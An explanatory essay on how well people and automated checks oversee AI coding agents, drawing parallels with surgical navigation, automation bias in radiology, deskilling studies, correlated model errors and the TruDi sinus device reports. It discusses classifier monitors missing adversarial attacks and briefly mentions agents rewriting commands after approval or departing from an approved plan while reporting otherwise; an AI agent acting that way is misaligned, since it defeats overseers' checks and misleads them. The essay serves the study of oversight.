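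Approval fatigue could explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command early in the session. Some may never have read the requests closely, and others may have read the command without understanding what it would do. The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

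A classifier replaced most permission requests. This separate automated check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. This "auto mode" has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions since 14 August 2026. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The article does not give the share of safe commands it blocked, so the comparison does not show how well it let safe commands through, which a good reviewer also has to do.

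These figures also show how much a human reviewer would add to the classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of an error passing two checks is

*P(first check misses) × P(second check misses, given that the first has missed)*

The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, or 11.0%. The testers had approved 110 of those (95%), so the two checks together would have missed 10.4% of the commands, barely fewer than the classifier alone. The testers did slightly worse on the commands the classifier missed than on the rest, so they could not compensate for its misses.

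Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the artificial attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted into records of coding work. The attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so it should miss a smaller share of dangerous actions in ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The testers' results may not apply to such reviews, because a developer checking one important change to their own system knows more and has more reason to be careful than a tester clicking through dozens of requests.

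### Approval and interruption with experience

As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's later article, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

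Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the frequency of interruptions is weak evidence of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Someone who approves each action can also redirect the agent when it asks, without interrupting it. And people who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

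In interviews with Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers said they rarely watched the agent at work and noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Some found it more effective to stop the agent and start again than to correct it partway through. If Claude Code's users work the same way, many of their interruptions may come only after a problem has become obvious.

Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks become harder. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls by business customers and other developers. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones. The true figures may be higher, because Anthropic could not see later reviews in its customers' systems.

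Many organisations still depend on human judgement when they use AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and others of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### Approving a plan

A user can also approve the agent's plan before the work begins. This looks like a better use of limited attention, because a plan is short, in ordinary language and easy to change. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the idea with 248 crowd workers and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each participant handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's first plan was correct and three for which it was flawed.

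Each participant belonged to one of four groups. The first could edit the plan, the second could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out, the third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

In the two groups that could not edit the plans, participants trusted about 87% of the correct plans but distrusted only about 13% of the flawed ones. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. A short tutorial had explained this rule, but at least 80% of participants in these groups trusted the plan.

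People judged somewhat better than the 13% figure suggests. The study counted a plan as flawed if it received less than the top mark, and one of the flawed plans still led to the right result 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, so it was reasonable to trust that plan.

Editing the plans did not improve people's judgement. In all four groups, trust matched the quality of the plan in about half of cases. The effect on results depended on the task:

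- In the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%.
- In a task about setting alarms, where the original plan was correct, editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to 79%, because some people damaged the plan.
- In a travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. Reviewing each action raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%.

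Across all six tasks, the groups succeeded between 47% and 56% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Taking part in planning or execution also made the work more demanding. Current agents write far better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so their users have fewer flaws to find and more chances to damage a plan that was already sound. However, better plans do not make users more skilled at finding the flaws that remain.

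Developers may be better judges of plans for their own projects. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that people read plans more critically than individual requests, although a rejection does not prove that the plan contained an error, because the user may have preferred another approach.

Planning with the agent is one of four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish, alongside setting limits, monitoring and review. When planning, developers questioned the agent about its design, broke large tasks into pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They struggled most with how much to specify. Agents often misread a vague plan, but writing out every detail could take so long that using an agent no longer saved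 time.

Several developers then relied on the approved plan when they reviewed the work. One said, "I just look at the plan", and added that they did not care what happened in between. This is risky when an agent departs from its plan, especially since its final report may still follow the plan.

An approval applies only to what the person saw. Wang and colleagues describe the gap that can open between a check and the action that follows, for example if the agent rewrites a command after the user approves it. The equivalent in surgery is a reference array that slips after the surgeon has accepted the registration. A simple remedy for commands is for the software to tie the approval to the exact text and the current version of the files, and ask for approval again if either changes. A plan is harder to protect this way because it leaves many details open.

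### What a hundred approvals achieve

To illustrate what an approval step achieves, suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 5 of them wrong, and the user judges them as well as the group in the mock operating room judged alignments, with 70% sensitivity and 77% specificity.

- The user catches 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 of the wrong actions.
- The other 1.5 go ahead.
- The user also blocks 95 × 0.23, or about 22, of the sound actions.

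With approval, 2% of the actions that go ahead are wrong, down from 5%. But about six in seven rejections are mistaken. A user who keeps finding that their objections were unfounded may start to approve more readily, and will then catch fewer errors.

If *Feeling the Stakes* used the two terms the other way round, the user would catch about four errors, miss about one and block nearly 29 sound actions, so the overall result would be similar.

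Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the errors and interruptions cost. On average, an approval step pays for itself if

*p × s × L > (1 − p) × (1 − q) × B + R*

Here *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity. *L* is the loss when a wrong action goes ahead, *B* the loss from blocking a sound one and *R* the loss from each review. The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the loss from false stops and reviewing.

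The table assumes that a false stop wastes one minute and a review takes ten seconds. The last column shows how long it would have to take to fix a wrong action for approval to save time overall. The "habitual approver" catches 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and accepts 97% of sound actions, which is roughly the approval rate in ordinary use.

| Reviewer | Wrong actions in 100 | Caught | Missed | Sound actions blocked | Break-even loss |
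|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-room group | 50 | 35 | 15 | 12 | Under 1 minute |
| Mock-room group | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 22 | 11 minutes |
| Mock-room group | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23 | 56 minutes |
| Habitual approver | 5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3 | 29 minutes |

The first row is closest to the experiment. In both groups, the share of correct decisions was about halfway between sensitivity and specificity, which implies that roughly half of the alignments were wrong. Even a mediocre reviewer is useful when errors are that common, but when they are rare, most objections are false alarms, and the same reviewer is worth having only if an error would do serious harm. The calculation may also overestimate the reviewer's usefulness in the third row, because people who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

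The amount of review needed also depends on the agent's quality, but not only on its accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a study called READY in which two systems' accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The difference presumably depends on how well each system's errors can be identified beforehand, since review helps most when it concentrates on cases that are likely to be wrong.

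### One criterion or many

A surgeon approves few alignments in an operation, and each time judges whether the drawn bone lies close enough to the real one. That depends on a distance in millimetres, even if nobody in the room can measure it. An agent's supervisor may have to judge a package installation, a database query and an email to a customer within a few minutes. Each has its own standard, and the right decision often depends on what the user wanted, which cannot be measured. The 70% and 77% therefore cannot be used to estimate how well people supervise agents.

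The surgical evidence is useful mainly because the conditions were so favourable. Participants made only six decisions, after practising, with one clear criterion and a picture of exactly what they had to judge, yet they still accepted many wrong alignments. Tiredness from hundreds of requests cannot explain those mistakes, so having AI agents ask for approval less often would probably solve only part of the problem. Telling people to be careful may not solve the rest, since the participants who felt that more was at stake checked more but did not clearly judge better.

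They needed better evidence. A second X-ray, taken from the side, would show the depth that the first one flattens. Such evidence is easier to get with agents, because software can often show what a command will do before it runs. In Grigorev's case, it would have shown a list of what the command would affect, including the live database.

Approval best suits actions that would be hard or impossible to undo and whose effects the software can display. There may be few of them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it classified were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask for approval eight times, and the user could give each request proper attention. The estimate came from a language model that classified each call in isolation, so it may have missed actions that were harmful only in combination. Some reversible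 mistakes also do a lot of harm, and a fixed rule for when to require approval would need to include those.

For more routine actions, software-enforced limits may protect the user better than permission requests. By Wang and colleagues' untested estimate, human review could have addressed the error in 31 of the 95 failed runs they studied, but it was never the most direct remedy. Setting the goal, the limits and the required evidence at the start could have addressed it in 64. One of the interviewed developers already works partly this way, with a list of things the agent may never delete. Once the list is right, it protects those files even if the developer would have missed the danger in a permission request.

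## Navigated drilling, surgical skill and independent checks

Some surgical systems also enforce limits in software. Navigated control tracks a powered drill continuously and stops it when the tip reaches the edge of a permitted area. This area excludes the structures to protect, which someone marks on the patient's CT scan before the operation. The automatic stop can prevent injuries, but a surgeon who relies on it may learn less about where the dangerous areas are. That knowledge matters most when the registration is wrong, because the limit is then in the wrong place too.

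### Drilling behind the ear

In a mastoidectomy, the surgeon drills away as much infected bone behind the ear as possible without injuring the facial nerve, the tiny bones of the ear, the dura or the sigmoid sinus (a large vein that drains the brain).

Luz, Mueller and colleagues, in *Automation in Surgery*, tested navigated control with 14 people who had just finished medical school or were close to finishing, none of whom had performed the operation before. After two practice runs by hand, each drilled one artificial skull with the system and one without it. The order varied between participants. Sensors in most of the protected structures recorded injuries. The sigmoid sinus lay further out than usual, which made injury more likely.

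| | Without navigated control | With navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Reported workload (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Reported frustration (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Average reaction time to a sound while drilling | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have been serious in a real patient. Three injuries are too few to establish the benefit on their own (an exact test comparing each participant's two operations gives *p* = 0.25). But a senior surgeon who did not know which skulls had been drilled with the system also judged complications less likely with it, and that difference was significant. The surgeon rated the overall quality of the drilling about the same in both conditions.

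Participants' heart rates were lower with navigated control, but they found the work harder. False stops probably explain much of the added difficulty. The drill also stopped when the cameras could not track it, and participants had to look up from the microscope to the navigation screen to find out why. Better tracking might remove much of the extra time and frustration.

The researchers also interrupted each operation to test situation awareness, meaning how well participants knew what they had done and what lay around the drill. Participants judged distances to the protected structures about equally well with and without the system, and did not differ significantly in recalling completed steps or estimating the time left. But they correctly answered an average of 1.0 of three questions about the skull's particular anatomy with the system, compared with 1.64 without it. This is weak evidence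 that the system reduced situation awareness, because only one of the four measures showed a difference, and a two-sided test would not have found that difference significant.

In a later experiment, seven experienced surgeons performed the same simulated operation by hand and with navigated control. With the system, they achieved better results and showed less physical strain, but worked more slowly and again reported a higher workload. Neither experiment tested how people performed without the system after growing used to it.

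### Training with the system and operating without it

The same group tested this in a further experiment with 21 advanced medical students. Each first performed a mastoidectomy by hand. Over five practice sessions of about 90 minutes, 10 students continued by hand and 11 used navigated control. The skulls varied in anatomy, and everyone received feedback that compared their work with a model result. Then all 21 operated by hand again.

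In this last operation, no student in either group injured a protected structure. Before training, one student in the manual group and two in the other group had done so. Both groups worked faster, drilled better and reported a lower workload than before. Across all students, the average error in estimating the remaining time fell from 11.2 to 2.2 minutes, and the average number of correct answers about the anatomy rose from 1.1 to 2.0 out of three. None of these improvements differed significantly between the groups.

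The data therefore neither show nor rule out that training with navigated control harmed the students' skill. Injuries were so rare at the start that comparing them at the end could hardly reveal a difference. The two groups' gains in drilling quality differed somewhat, though not significantly (*p* just under 0.10), and an experiment with 21 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. The experiment also tested only how beginners learn, so it cannot show whether an experienced surgeon's skill would fade.

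The result is still plausible, because the students who trained with the system did all the drilling themselves. They decided where to drill next, and they could see the bone and compare it with the screen. The system intervened only at the edge of the permitted area, which may have helped them learn where that edge was. A system that did the drilling for them would have given them much less practice.

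### Experienced readers and wrong advice

Skilled people can still follow a wrong display if they don't use their skill to question it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

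| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced automation bias but did not remove it. When the system's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to judge the mammogram correctly, but they still misjudged more than half. All three experience groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at cases with correct suggestions could not tell which radiologists would do well when the system was wrong.

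The drop would probably be a different size in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The drop is also measured between right and wrong advice, so it combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm from bad ones.

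Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* than in *Automation bias in mammography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms in brain scans, including some where the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only seven of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. A mark on a scan may be easier to reject than a rating, as used in the mammography study, because the reader can inspect the marked spot.

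Marks that a system fails to make may be harder to guard against than false ones. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers looked at the same images with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less thoroughly when they expect a system to search for them.

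### Losing a skill and never learning it

In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues distinguish two risks. Experienced professionals may lose skills they have (deskilling), and trainees may never acquire them ("never skilling").

The most direct medical evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that in the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without it. In the three months after, the rate in examinations they still did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But nobody randomised the patients or doctors, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The study also could not show whether any loss of skill lasted.

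Several randomised experiments have tested how AI assistance affects learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant. After up to 35 minutes of coding, everyone took a quiz without AI. According to a summary by Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the coding.

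The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is the skill a supervisor of coding agents most needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned this by running into more errors and having to fix them. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

- Four participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%.
- Four who repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code averaged 24%.
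- Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves averaged 65%.

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more able or motivated ones may have done more themselves. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison between participants with and without the assistant.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among 55 computer science students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on three coding tasks, compared with 69% for those with ordinary web search. On a quiz straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT group had apparently learned less at the start rather than forgotten faster. Some quiz questions were about details of the submitted code, which students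 who had not written it were bound to know less well.

Even people who already have a skill may perform worse just after using AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some of them with AI help, and removed the AI before the last three. In their second, better-controlled experiment, which analyzed 585 people, those who had been given AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the control group. People who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The whole experiment took about 15 minutes, so lost practice or reluctance to make an effort seems a more likely cause than lost knowledge. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, found that people's scores with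 AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it.

The effect may not apply to everyone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached elite contest teams. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments do not establish lasting skill loss, and cites one experiment that found no decline after the help ended. There is reasonable evidence that people learn less about a task when AI does it for them, but little evidence so far that experienced people permanently lose skills they already have.

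### What a check shares with the result

A check can fail because the person cannot recognise the error, or because the check repeats it. Even a highly skilled surgeon who reads the same misaligned display twice will probably get the same wrong position both times. A check can also be quite independent and still catch very little. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the testers' misses were only weakly correlated with the automated classifier's (about 0.09), but the testers added almost nothing because they caught so few dangerous commands. More independent testers who caught equally few would have added little more.

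The checks available to surgeons and to users of agents differ in how much they share with the result.

| Check | What it shares with the result | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the registered display again | Scan, registration and tracking | The whole scan is out of place |
| Touching a landmark | Scan, tracking and often the pointer | Tissue has moved elsewhere |
| Taking a fresh scan | The surgeon's interpretation of images | Tissue moves after the scan |
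| Asking the agent whether it is right | Model, instructions and tool results | The agent misunderstood the request |
| Asking a second model to review the trace | Tool results and perhaps much of the training data | The trace contains a false entry |
| Reading the source data | The user's understanding of the task | The user overlooked a relevant source |
| Running the real system | The user's choice of what to try | A fault in a case nobody tried |

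Touching a landmark tests the alignment, but the test may be less independent than it looks. Suppose the team registers the patient with a badly calibrated pointer, then touches a landmark with the same pointer held at a similar angle. The same error affects both measurements, so the tip can appear in the right place even though the scan is misaligned. A different, correctly calibrated instrument could reveal the problem. A new scan gives information about the anatomy that doesn't depend on the old registration, but if the surgeon navigates on it, the new alignment needs its own check.

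Running the finished program or reading the source data tests an agent's work without relying on its own account. Asking the agent is much less informative when the same false information is still in its context. A second model starts without that context, but if it sees only the first agent's log, it can't detect that a logged item is missing from the cart. Giving the second model access to the cart would improve the check more than switching to a different model.

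Checks that are more independent of the agent's work usually demand more of the supervisor. Anyone can ask an agent whether it is sure, but choosing a test that would expose an error or recognising a wrong figure in raw data takes knowledge of the task. If people lose that knowledge or never acquire it, they may have to rely on the least independent checks.

### Reviews by a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a different model adds. The experiment used 30 pieces of work written by a Claude model, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors among them. In 900 sessions, reviewers looked for these errors.

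When the same model reviewed the work in a new session, without the original conversation, it scored 28.6% on a measure that rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms. It scored 27.1% when it reviewed in the same session, and the difference was not significant. Using a different model for one of two reviews helped more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude.

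GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a capable one. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews all lacked the model's original output, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even the best pair in this comparison missed more than 40% of the errors.

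*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tests a second model more strictly, by whether its review makes the final program more correct. This test counts both the errors the reviewer fixes and the working code it breaks when it is mistaken. A reviewer that finds many errors but raises many false alarms could do well on Song's count of errors found and badly on this test.

### Mistakes that different models share

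Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Two leading models may therefore be less independent than their different names suggest.

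Some questions have one tempting wrong answer, which may account for part of this agreement. But models also share errors when they give a number instead of choosing from a list. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated the probability of events in 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on everyday calculations and measured how far they got the same questions right. The correlations between models ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

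Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by compressing their answers together, since answers that share more structure compress into less space. This measure, taken from answers to open-ended prompts, modestly predicted which pairs of models would give the same wrong answers on separate tests. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou suspect the gain was small because current models are so alike, even though the 38 came from 20 providers.

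Similar problems affect tests that models write. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which such tests reproduced the error patterns of the model that wrote them and missed the more varied mistakes that people make. A second model that writes tests for the first can therefore leave the same gaps, even if both sets of tests pass.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

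Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of all errors. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss an error is

*p² + ρp(1 − p)*

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss an error if they are independent, and the second is the increase from correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% of errors independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. The table also includes the lowest and highest correlations from *The ORCA Benchmark* for comparison.

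| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.65 | 6.9% | 69% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A second reviewer with a correlation of 0.5 with the first still cuts missed errors from 10% to 5.5%. But someone who assumed the two were independent would expect only 1%, underestimating the risk more than fivefold. A weaker but independent reviewer can be the better choice. One that missed half of all errors would leave 5%, slightly less than the strong but correlated reviewer.

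The correlations in the table come from models answering questions, and models may share more or fewer misses when they review work. Kim's 60% cannot be used as *ρ*, because it measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. To estimate *ρ* for a particular pair, a team could plant errors in typical work and count how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss.

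### How well surgical training matches agent supervision

The experiments on navigated control provide little evidence about what happens to people who delegate whole tasks. The students who trained with it still practised nearly every part of the operation, whereas the user of an agent may practise only writing instructions and reading results. The students were more like a programmer who writes code by hand while software blocks dangerous commands. The studies of programmers are more relevant to delegation, although they used chat assistants, which still left people more to do than an agent would.

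Surgeons also usually learn an operation without navigation before they depend on it. Many people who supervise agents may never have done the task by hand, and new programmers may have less chance to learn it from others. In the interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most junior developers said that learning through AI was shallower than working things out themselves. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. The interviews didn't measure skill, but the developers' impressions fit the lower quiz scores in the experiments.

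One remedy Ong and colleagues propose is that doctors do a minimum amount of work without AI, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the workload is low. They would also withhold AI from trainees until they have basic competence, and test clinicians with simulated AI failures. Nobody seems to have tested such a programme for people who supervise agents. In a modest version, supervisors would occasionally do a task themselves before seeing the agent's result, which would give them practice and an answer the agent had not influenced.

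Supervisors who lack the skill to judge the work can still use checks that someone else has designed. For example, a person who cannot read code can enter a charge and an equal refund, then check whether the total is zero. But someone who understood the task had to choose that test, and the supervisor would need their help again when the task changed.

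## The TruDi sinus navigation reports

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers knew what had gone wrong because they had set it up. After an injury in a real operation, someone has to work out the cause from whatever records remain. That has proved difficult with TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, even though US manufacturers must report serious injuries to a regulator.

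Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling TruDi in 2018 and added machine-learning software to it in 2021. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments inside the patient's head. Reportedly, cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

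All of these reports are unconfirmed. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any of the injuries.

### Two strokes and two lawsuits

The two patients who had strokes, Erin Ralph in June 2022 and Donna Fernihough in May 2023, were both having a balloon sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Marc Dean, a Texas surgeon, performed both operations. Each woman alleges that TruDi's AI contributed to an injury to her carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

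Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product for marketing, went ahead despite Dean's warning of unresolved problems, and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. The FDA's 2020 clearance, reproduced on the website Innolitics, lists another company, Biosense Webster, as the physical manufacturer.

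Dean is an important witness to what the screen showed, and his interests conflict. A surgeon has reason to blame the device for an injury, but Acclarent also paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024.

Ralph first tried to find out whom to sue. Her petition gave three possible causes of her stroke: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation system. A trial court ordered Acclarent to testify before she filed suit. An appeals court overturned the order in June 2024, in a procedural decision that did not address the cause of the stroke. Justice Walker (2024) wrote in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that Ralph had not shown why the benefit of this testimony outweighed the burden on the company.

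By then Ralph had a statement from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, but her lawyer called both inconclusive. The monitoring seemed to have worked properly. The lawyer said Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

Ralph then sued in Dallas. A filing cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) shows that in January 2025 she was asking the court to make Dean, who was not a party to the case, hand over evidence. In February 2026, Mealey's reported in *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the two sides in a suit matching Fernihough's to settle a similar dispute over evidence themselves. Neither court seems to have ruled on what caused the strokes.

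### What the 2021 software did

TruDi uses magnetism instead of cameras to find an instrument. A pad near the patient generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system calculates the tip's position from that current. A tracker on the patient's forehead corrects for head movement. The system updates the displayed position ten times a second.

The 2021 software added two features, which Acclarent (2021) described in a press release. TruSeg labels structures on the scan, such as the eyes and brain, and alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. Charles Ebert, a surgeon and Acclarent consultant quoted in Kean (2022), calls these structures "anti-targets" and says surgeons can also mark points themselves, for example on an artery. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

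As described, both features analyse the scan, and neither calculates the position of the instrument's tip. The FDA's 2023 clearance of TruDi's third version, also on Innolitics, lists the tracking technology as unchanged from the second. The third version's only changes to these features are manual editing of the labels and a three-dimensional view of the route. A labelling error should therefore not change the instrument's displayed position.

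It could still mislead the surgeon about where the instrument is relative to the anatomy. If the software outlined an artery 5 mm too far to one side, a correctly displayed tip could appear to be 5 mm clear of the artery while touching it. If the software failed to label the artery, no alert would sound, and a surgeon who had come to rely on alerts might take the silence to mean that the tip was safe. A surgeon could reasonably describe either failure as the system giving the wrong position.

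The documents also do not rule out a direct effect on the displayed position. They describe the design and the tests but not the code, and a software update can break a part of a program that its developers did not mean to change.

### The curette recall

A later TruDi update did cause a position error. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the displayed tip of the TruDi curette, a small scraping tool, did not match its actual tip when surgeons used it with software version 2.3.1. The notice lists possible harms including a cerebrospinal fluid leak, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change".

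In September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the 141 affected systems until they had installed version 2.3.2. The notice does not give the size of the error or describe the design change that caused it, and it does not mention machine learning. Both strokes followed operations with a balloon, so the recall does not explain them, but it does show that a change to TruDi's software could put an instrument in the wrong place on the screen.

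The fault may have been hard to notice in the operating room. The software needs the position of each instrument's tip relative to the sensor, and a wrong value for the curette could explain an error confined to that tool. If so, a surgeon who touched a landmark with the registration probe would have found the display accurate, and would have seen the error only by touching the landmark with the curette.

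### Accuracy in ordinary operations

Surgeons at UTHealth Houston measured TruDi's accuracy during routine sinus surgery, using version 2.3 of the software. They saved images of the screen at chosen points in the anatomy, and one senior surgeon later estimated the target registration error from each image. The team also calculated the error independently from the system's case log. Their paper, *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), reports an error below 1 mm in 80% of the measurements and an average below 1.5 mm in every part of the sinuses. Martin Citardi, who led the study, said this was better than both surgeons' expectations and earlier published results.

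Senior surgeons had smaller errors than trainees. Citardi noted that the person who registers the patient is often the least experienced in the room, and that surgeons tend to overestimate their own accuracy. Citardi was a paid consultant to Acclarent at the time (Johnson & Johnson, 2018), so an independent repeat of the study would be useful.

The result is good evidence that TruDi usually works well, but weak evidence about rare failures. If the display were badly wrong in one operation in 1,000, a study of 50 operations would have a 95% chance of including no such failure. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 operations without such a failure. A system could therefore perform very well in this study and still have injured ten people over four years.

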